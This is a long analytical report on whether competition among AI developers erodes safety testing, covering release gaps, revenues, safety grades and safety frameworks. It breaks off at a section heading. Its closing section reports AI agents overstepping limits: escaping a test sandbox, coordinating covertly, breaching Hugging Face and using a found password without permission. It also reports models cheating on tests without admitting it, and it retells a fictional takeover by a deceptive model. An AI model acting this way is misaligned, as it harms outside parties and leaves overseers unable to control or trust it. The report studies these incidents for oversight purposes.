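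American companies are still closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals, whose models have trailed the American frontier by four to 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Easing competition inside the United States might therefore reduce pressure on the leading companies more than widening the lead over China would.

The time between releases is easy to measure but hard to interpret. The models that set records in Epoch's list from September 2024 to April 2025 arrived 96, 104 and 16 days apart. Shorter intervals may mean that companies are hurrying, or that they are dividing the same yearly progress into smaller steps. The Decoder notes that the jumps between leading models have become smaller.

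Releases that come close together are also weak evidence of an intense race. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, points out that in a single fortnight in June 2026 both companies released flagship models, called for a global slowdown and filed to go public. But if two companies each independently released a model every 12 weeks, a given release would still fall within two weeks of a rival's about a third of the time.

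### What falling behind costs

Enmity depends only on how much worse it is to lose to a safe rival than to win, so the size of the market is the wrong measure of the prize. If first and second place were each worth a trillion dollars, neither company would have a reason to cut corners to come first.

Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, and in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, the company said it expects such payments to remain "the substantial majority of total revenue", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic must keep paying for computing power.

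Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 was a partial test of what happens when a company's models fall behind. Revenue grew 45 percent from the second quarter, to $16.8 billion, after growing about two and a half times from the first quarter to the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to models that users liked less than OpenAI's, though he also mentions claims that demand dips in the summer. Growth that fast would probably have slowed anyway. Anthropic seems to have lost some growth but not existing sales.

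Customers also seem to care less about which model leads the index than the frequent lead changes might suggest. No Anthropic model led the ECI in 2025, yet Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025. Customers may care more about particular uses, such as coding, than about a general score. They also care about price. *The big takeaways and big questions from Anthropic's S-1* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI is winning market share by charging less than Anthropic. Competition on price need not make models more dangerous.

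Heavy spending on computing power makes lost sales more damaging. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If rivals had taken a tenth of that revenue and Anthropic's costs had stayed the same, the loss would have more than tripled, to about $2.3 billion.

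Future commitments are far larger. *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay those three companies at least $269 billion in total over the coming years, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Including other suppliers, chips and conditional deals, Kahn puts the total at up to $808 billion. Among Anthropic's rivals, Meta is trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX has a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Capital spending is an ambiguous sign of rivalry, because a monopolist facing the same demand would also build data centres. It is a clearer sign of how much a company could lose if its customers left.

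A company's beliefs about the future may raise the stakes more than its current sales do. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic's main plan is to use AI to speed up its own research, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A company that believes this has a large e, regardless of its current sales.

The stock market could also add pressure. Legal experts told NPR that a public company may hesitate to make decisions that hurt its share price, such as delaying a risky model, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders can't easily force them to hurry. The founders and staff also own a great deal of stock, which gives them their own reason to care about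 the price.

### How much speed safety work costs

Safety work can slow a developer by using computing power and staff or by delaying a model, and the size of the slowdown differs greatly between the two. ChinaTalk used an Institute for Progress estimate that each doubling of computing power is worth about 3.25 months of progress. On that basis, a company that moved 5 percent of its research computing power to safety would fall behind by about a week, and one that moved 10 percent would fall behind by about two weeks.

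A delay sets a company back by its full length, unless the company can use the time for other work. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. At 14 points a year, that is about 1.6 points of progress, more than Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro in June. Competitive pressure is therefore likely to affect a company's schedule before its safety budget, and a company could truthfully report a growing safety budget while shortening its tests. How long developers test their models is a better indicator of this pressure than their safety budgets, if outsiders can obtain the dates.

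Faster progress does not change this comparison by itself. If every company doubled its speed, a six-week delay would set a company back twice as many points, but a four-week lead would also be twice as large in points. Faster progress could still make safety work harder, since some tests take a fixed number of days however quickly AI writes the code. Anthropic tells investors that its use of AI in research may improve models' capabilities faster than it can develop safeguards for them.

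Published figures on safety effort are hard to compare. Moving 100 researchers to safety would involve just under 2 percent of Anthropic's staff of about 5,300, but 20 percent of the staff at a company of 500. Companies also decide for themselves what counts as safety work, which often overlaps with product development.

Amodei has compared Anthropic to a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour, could now go 200 and chooses 90. WPXI reports that he said the company would spend the rest of the "surplus" on building the model properly. Taken literally, Anthropic is giving up more than half of its possible speed but still moving faster than before. But nobody outside the company can check how fast it could have gone.

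### What rivals can see

Companies learn about their rivals from released models, benchmarks, customers and now stock-market filings. Cloud providers can learn more. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, and these sales accounted for 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic has warned that these companies, which also compete with it, have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", according to Hindustan Times.

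Unreleased models are much harder to see. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* relays a November 2026 Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about internal models more capable than the public ones. The ECI therefore measures the gap between released products, while managers deciding whether to shorten a test are more likely to compare their best internal model with a guess about what a rival has.

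More visibility could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the model. Adding closeness, the size of the prize, what developers give up for safety, and visibility into one index would therefore require assuming that visibility always has the same effect. Readers also couldn't tell from the total which of the four had changed. A rising ECI score measures speed and would rise in the same way with a single developer, although Globaia places the ECI chart under the heading "The Race No One Agreed To Run".

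### Grading safety effort

The best-known comparison of safety efforts is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. For the previous edition, an independent panel of experts assigned the grades, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), and companies could answer a survey. The index uses the US grading scale, from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F.

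| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Four of the eight companies in both editions received a lower grade in 2026, and only Meta improved. Some of these changes may be small, because OpenAI was only 0.02 points short of a C+, which starts at 2.3 on the usual scale. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a company's models behave in use. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing and four concern existential safety, so a company may be able to raise its grade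 by publishing more documents without making its models safer.

The overall grade can also hide the changes most relevant to racing. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Yet Anthropic kept its C+, and Meta's grade went up. We would expect companies that feared losing ground to weaken such promises, but they might also do so because the promises were vague or impractical.

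The companies with the most advanced models receive the best grades. This could be because competing at the frontier makes developers safer, but a simpler explanation is that rich companies can afford both large models and large safety teams, and attract more attention from regulators and journalists. The low grades of xAI and DeepSeek fit the theory that companies that are behind take more risks, but smaller safety teams or different national rules could also explain them.

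### Linking pressure to safety outcomes

Faster progress and more frequent changes of leader in 2024 could also have a common cause. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began rising 90 percent faster in April of that year, and links this to the rise of reasoning models and developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. New methods that several companies could copy would produce both effects, even if no company felt more pressure than before.

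Even basic facts depend on how companies report them. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, while The Indian Express reports $8.95 billion, and both take their figures from the prospectus. The larger figure fits the newspaper's statement that these costs were 55 percent of revenue. Companies may also change their behaviour once an indicator matters. If a law or an index rewarded long delays, a company could announce a late release date and then release on the earlier date it had planned all along.

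Researchers could deal with some of these problems by comparing releases by the same company. They would record how far ahead or behind the company was in the weeks before each release, and give outside testers the same number of hours to look for serious flaws in every model. They would then compare releases that followed an unexpected advance by a rival with releases that didn't. The comparison would be strongest if the rival's timing had changed for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a power failure at a data centre or a late delivery of chips.

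The small number of releases is a serious obstacle to measuring the effect of pressure. Suppose testers find a serious flaw in 50 percent of models released under normal conditions and 70 percent of those released under pressure. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 90 releases of each kind. At the rate of 17 new leading models in 28 months, collecting 180 would take about 25 years. Including less capable models would be faster, but their developers may face different pressure.

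Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies could provide more data. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, who have access similar to its employees'. If they recorded every planned safety test and whether the company ran, shortened or dropped it, a single release could supply hundreds of observations. These would not be fully independent, because one executive's decision to hurry could affect all of them. Researchers would still need data on many releases from several companies.

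Epoch AI's data show how close developers are to one another, and the Future of Life Institute grades their safety efforts. A study linking the two would need records for each release, which companies don't routinely publish.

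## Whether competition shortens safety testing

Developers rarely publish how long they test a model, so most of the evidence comes from staff who talk to journalists, from outside evaluators, and from the dates on published documents. This evidence suggests that testers had days instead of months before some releases. In a few cases, there are good reasons to think that the developer chose the release date because of a rival's plans.

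### What testers do before a release

Testers try to answer many questions about a new model. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested whether the safeguards held, whether the model was honest, whether it could sabotage its users' work, whether it noticed it was being tested, and whether it had dangerous abilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's usual order of safety checks. Automated tests first check for signs that a model has crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside evaluators. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff must then show that their safeguards reduce the risk enough for release.

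Much of safety testing is slow because testers have to find out how to get the most from a model. A criminal may have months to experiment with prompts and tools, so a test that fails to bring out a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. When testers find a serious flaw, engineers also have to fix it and test the model again.

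Rare failures take even longer to find by hand. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. An automated system might run that many overnight, but 50 experts making 20 attempts a day each would need a month.

When managers set a release date in advance, there is usually still time for the automated tests. Deep dives are easier to drop, since OpenAI's advisory group decides whether to request them and the company promises outside evaluation only "when available and feasible". Fixing problems comes last, so the time for it may also be cut. The system card is the easiest to postpone, since a company can release a model without one.

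### From Bing Chat to GPT-5

The earliest cases offer unusually direct evidence of rivalry. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, alarmed Google and gave Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, a chance to take users from Google's search engine. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft launched Bing Chat the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Within days of its launch, Bing Chat had produced messages declaring love to a New York Times columnist and threatening other users. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns, saying that long ones could confuse the model.

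Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg reported a month later that a senior manager had overruled staff who judged that it wasn't ready. Google replied that responsible AI remained a priority. The chatbots that Google and Microsoft released that year were too weak to cause a catastrophe, but competition between the two companies had led both to rush out products with visible faults.

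In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that the safety team had about a week for its main tests and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew the results. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's event and that a later analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's own limit for persuasion. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. This is the best evidence that competition shortened testing, because the reports describe the rival's event, the shortened tests and a problem that staff found only after the launch.

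On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had again cut its testing time. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports that it fell from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who described fewer resources as well as less time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that some researchers thought OpenAI no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. One tester called the haste "reckless".

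City AM links the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for GPT-4o because no particular rival launch explains the timing. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The reported times don't all measure the same thing:

| Model | Release | Reported time | What the figure covers |
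|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months | OpenAI's own testing |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About a week | OpenAI's main safety tests |
| New OpenAI models | Spring 2025 | Days, sometimes under a week | Time for some staff and outside testers |
| o3 | April 2025 | Three weeks | METR's access to an early version |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks | METR's access |

The six months for GPT-4 are also a poor baseline. Microsoft ran Bing Chat on a version of GPT-4 from February 2023, so the public was using the model about a month before OpenAI officially released it. The table therefore supports the claim that some tests became much shorter, but it doesn't show a steady decline.

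### Cards that came late

Several developers also released models in 2025 before publishing their test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in late August. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities before the release.

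Nobody has shown that a rival caused any of these delays. A late card doesn't prove that the tests were short, since the company may have done them and not yet written them up. But outsiders can't tell whether a company tested carefully until the card appears, and by then customers have been using the model for weeks.

City AM noted in April 2025 that neither Britain nor the United States had binding rules on testing. Company safety frameworks have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. This discourages companies from staying silent, though a company can still publish a report on a short test.

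### What outside evaluators could do in 2026

An evaluator's access to a model matters as much as the number of days it has for testing. For METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a second version without the usual restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions about its key claims on risk. Ordinary customers don't get this much access, which can save an evaluator weeks of guessing.

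METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account, so readers might not learn if evaluators thought they had too little time. The lack of public complaints is therefore weak evidence that the tests were long enough.

METR's main result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR chose to interpret the model's behaviour, and more days of testing would not necessarily have solved that problem. More time would not necessarily help when a model recognises tests, either. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, could not get meaningful results for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often realised that it was in a test. Rodriguez (2026) says in a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, testers told the company they couldn't tell whether the model was safe.

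In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). A company in a hurry can interpret an unclear result in its own favour. More time would help it design a better test only if its researchers knew how.

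Evaluators also need access before a company starts using a model internally. METR tested GPT-5 for four weeks before its public release, but did not cover misuse, persuasion or whether the model's aims matched its developers' intentions. Some of the dangers it did examine could arise before release, and METR thought that developers should ideally assess these before or during training. Four weeks of testing before a public launch may therefore be weak evidence of how long the company tested a model before its own staff relied on it.

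### Other reasons why tests get shorter

Automation can shorten testing without making it worse. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (October 2026) that it had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Its goal was for the system to match or beat the hundreds of people who took part in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such flaws. After comparing the system with bounties it ran between April and September, the company declared the goal met, almost three months early.

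Anthropic judged its own success. The task also suits automation because a computer can easily check whether a question got past a filter. Automated tests are less useful for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. A person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities became apparent only two months into testing.

OpenAI also links automated testing to faster releases. It explains in the *Preparedness Framework* that it can now improve models with less training, releases them more often, and therefore needs tests that "scale". Competition may have contributed to the frequency of releases, so automation and competition are compatible explanations for shorter testing. A company could automate its tests because it is in a hurry and still test well.

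Safety tests have also become shorter because developers have more experience. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 partly because it was still inventing its methods. A company that already has a tested filter for questions about viruses can reuse it, and OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards. Experience explains shorter tests when a new model resembles the last one, but it is a less convincing explanation when the model can do something new, because the old safeguards may not cover it.

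Developers also release smaller updates. Suppose a company used to release two models a year and test each for nine weeks, and now releases six and tests each for three. It still does 18 weeks of testing a year, but some tests, such as an eight-week laboratory study, would no longer fit into the schedule.

Small changes also add up. Ten successive improvements of 5 percent make a model 63 percent better, although none looks important by itself. OpenAI's rules partly address this by requiring tests of any update that could plausibly reach a danger threshold its safeguards don't yet cover. But the rules' example of an incremental update that needs testing is one with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and someone has to notice the increase before the tests begin.

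Finally, a self-imposed deadline can weaken tests. Anthropic's first safety framework required tests every three months. Anthropic found that this pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and in one case it finished three days late because its staff wanted to improve their methods. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. As with the V-22's missing flight tests, the haste had a cause other than competition. It was easier to fix than competitive pressure, because Anthropic could change its own deadline without falling behind a rival.

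### OpenAI's rule about rivals

Some safety frameworks now state what a company may do if its competitors are less careful. OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* four days after the Financial Times report, as The Decoder noted. Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI writes that if another developer builds or releases a model with dangerous abilities and lacks comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in the same area of risk.

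Under its own conditions, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to back up that claim.

OpenAI's announcement shortened the rule to "we may adjust our requirements" before listing the conditions, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that sentence. Rodriguez later went further, presenting the rule in quotation marks as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", though OpenAI wrote nothing like this. A rival's shorter test would not be enough to trigger the rule, and the rule does not oblige OpenAI to respond.

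The rule still has weaknesses. OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold. It can easily be more protective than a rival that has no safeguards. The rule also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old standards if the rival later improves.

One argument for relaxing safeguards is that a careful company adds little danger by doing so when an attacker can already use a careless company's model. Suppose the careless company's model creates a 5 percent chance of a major attack each year, and six other companies relax their safeguards in response, each adding half a percentage point. Each could call its contribution small, but together they raise the risk to nearly 8 percent.

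OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this rule. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes other companies' models and any public evidence of how well protected they are. That part of the framework doesn't include the requirement to announce an adjustment. Critics have paid less attention to this provision than to the rule with four conditions.

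Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its safety framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing needs. If that increase applied to all of OpenAI's computing, it would delay progress by roughly a month, based on the Institute for Progress estimate. In 2025 OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, the highest level. But on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced its first model at that level in *Path to Astra*, it was still linking to the April 2025 version. OpenAI has also published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties, and says it will keep using both.

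### Anthropic's dropped pledge

According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally" because of a collective-action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledges that this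 situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on competitors. Most apply only to a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost or that has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
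| Every competitor with such a model has strong protections | To match or exceed them, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row is the situation that people who worry about racing fear most, and it may also be the most likely. If four competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of convincing Anthropic that their protections were strong, the chance that all four would succeed would be only 41 percent. Because the leading developer has changed often, Anthropic may also rarely be sure that it has a clear lead.

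In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, though he prefers an open admission to a promise the company would have broken later. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might do so if other developers didn't accept similar limits. But employees had told outsiders that the policy would bind the company. A rival deciding whether to slow down will probably trust Anthropic's next promise less.

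Anthropic also kept some requirements that don't depend on other companies. It promises to maintain at least its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a risk report every three to six months. If comparisons with competitors play a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report must explain them, and Anthropic's board and the independent trust that helps oversee the company must approve it. This rule is stricter than OpenAI's, but OpenAI's wording on pausing is now stronger, since it promises to halt development of models at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

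Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company may pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, in July, clarified that the threshold for automated research is not crossed if AI tools speed up the work but overall progress is no faster than before. This may be a sensible definition of runaway progress, but it also means that the promises in the first two rows of the table could take effect later, or never.

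Anthropic has slowed down even without the pledge. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei describes the measures as voluntary and unilateral, so the wait, unlike the promises in the table, doesn't depend on what competitors do.

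## How developers respond when their models show signs of misalignment

Pressure from a close rival may matter most when a model ignores an instruction or escapes from a test environment. A developer can't schedule these incidents as it can its safety tests. They are usually ambiguous, because the model may be misaligned or may have misread a badly written task, and finding out which can take weeks. Retraining the model until the behaviour stops, or closing the loophole it used, is quicker but may leave the cause in place. The lead at the frontier has typically lasted about seven weeks, so a four-week investigation would use up more than half of it.

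When a model shows signs of misalignment, the developer's staff have to notice them, work out what they mean, decide whether to stop, and decide when to resume. Competition can affect each of these steps.

### A fictional warning

*AI 2027*, a well-known fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how a developer's response to signs of misalignment could go wrong. In it, an American company, OpenBrain, relies on its newest model, Agent-4, for its research. Safety researchers find that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the tasks. Detectors that read its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. But the detectors sometimes give false alarms, and each oddity could have an innocent cause.

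In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI company's model, Agent-4, shows signs of misalignment, and the safety team wants to go back to an older model. The main argument against doing so is that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. After a leak to the press, the government joins the company in an oversight committee, and the chief executive suggests more training and closer monitoring so that work can continue at almost full speed. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. The fixes remove the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 designs its successor to be loyal to Agent-4, and people eventually lose control.

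The story isn't evidence about real companies, since its writers chose the ending and also wrote another in which the committee slows down and people stay in control. But it makes a specific prediction that we can compare with real events: people notice the problem and suspect the right cause, then carry on because a rival is close. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), another fictional scenario, gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind, which is closer to the position of the leading American companies.

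### Noticing the sign

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case that went fairly well. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model trained to work alone for very long periods. In one task, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on a public website. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results publicly.

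OpenAI's standard tests had missed this behaviour. The company noticed it by monitoring a small group of users, then suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions. It restored limited access several weeks before telling the public, and didn't say how long the suspension had lasted. The leak was harmless, but OpenAI couldn't undo it because other people had meanwhile copied the method in the model's public post, and several later record-setting entries credited it.

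A more serious incident began where OpenAI was watching less closely. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent in a training run on 8 May received a task that it couldn't complete without the internet. It tried and failed to break into a shared software service to get online. Within days, other agents were using the service as an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team saw an agent using the board.

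OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on its internal coding agents and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. This takes 20 percent more computing power, but only for the work being monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Companies that think a rival is close behind have a reason to use that computing power for training instead.

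Good monitoring can also miss a problem that nobody has thought to look for. Apollo Research's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July and listed in its *Scheming research*, found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in earlier models. In the same week, agents running on Sol with reduced safeguards took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo had tested for deception and sabotage, not attacks on outside companies, so its finding could still be correct.

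Developers cannot rely on models to report their own cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model it checked for cheating on cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

### Working out what it means

On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the message board to move through the network, but decided they didn't need to stop the test (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Hacking is expected in such a test, which may help explain why the activity looked less alarming than it was.

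On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared service and it crashed. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling incidents still did not understand the significance of the agents' communication. In June, staff seem to have treated the problem as a routine security matter. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, decision-makers meet to hear the evidence and weigh it against a rival's progress.

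Outside testers can also find signs of misalignment hard to interpret. In UK AISI's tests that summer, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions, including trying to create fake identities and insert malicious code into a public software project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI points out that UK AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack and put several systems off limits, but had also given them live internet access. The agents may therefore have misjudged an imprecise boundary or ignored a clear one. UK AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" while its investigation continued.

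Companies also have to pick serious signs out of many trivial ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, in which the company's monitor raised minor flags on about 7,400 tasks and serious ones on 34. In one of the serious cases, a user asked the model to find out why a program was sending duplicate notifications, and the model, without asking permission, used a password it had found, as an impatient employee might.

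Competition gives staff a reason to treat an ambiguous warning sign as harmless. If they call it harmless, work continues that evening, whereas calling it misalignment could delay them by a month while a rival keeps working. Staff can therefore classify borderline cases as harmless without lying.

### Stopping or continuing

In an invented example, a company would lose 100 units if it continued with a misaligned model. An investigation would prevent that loss, but the delay would lose the company 2 units. The company should investigate if it thinks the chance of misalignment is above 2 percent. If it has a close rival, the delay also brings a 30 percent chance of losing first place, which is worth 40 units. The expected loss from investigating rises to 14 units, so the company should investigate only if the chance of misalignment is above 14 percent. A warning sign with a 10 percent chance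 of being real would therefore lead a monopolist to investigate, but not a company with a close rival. Both would investigate at lower probabilities if they counted damage to outsiders.

Pausing could also set developers back further in the future. Rodriguez argues that a month's pause currently lets competitors get about a month ahead, but that a rival using AI to do all its research could make several months' progress in that time.

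OpenAI did stop its hacking tests once it understood that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part over six days, according to METR's investigation, which Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarises. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. A separate alert inside OpenAI on 19 July led to an investigation, which by the next day had linked the attack to the company's agents. OpenAI ended the tests, told the public about its agents' role on 21 July, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

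OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. If the two-week pause had stopped all its progress, OpenAI would have lost about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the recent rate of progress. That is less than the gap between two leading models in June, so OpenAI could pause without falling far behind, even in a close race.

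On 7 August OpenAI gave a reason for slowing down that was unrelated to the break-in. It said that Astra, a different model, might have critical hacking abilities, and that it would slow development until suitable safeguards were ready. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing its own model over cyber concerns. Dangerous abilities are easier to establish than misalignment because a tester can see whether a model completes an attack.

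Anthropic, OpenAI's closest American rival, disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Yet on 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and was pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A developer can evidently use a rival's pause to look safer as well as to catch up, at least for a while.

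OpenAI also shifted the burden of proof. In June, its staff needed a reason to stop a test. Under the August rules, if the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This weakens the incentive to assume that a warning is harmless, provided that staff follow the rule when an important run is at stake.

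### When to start again

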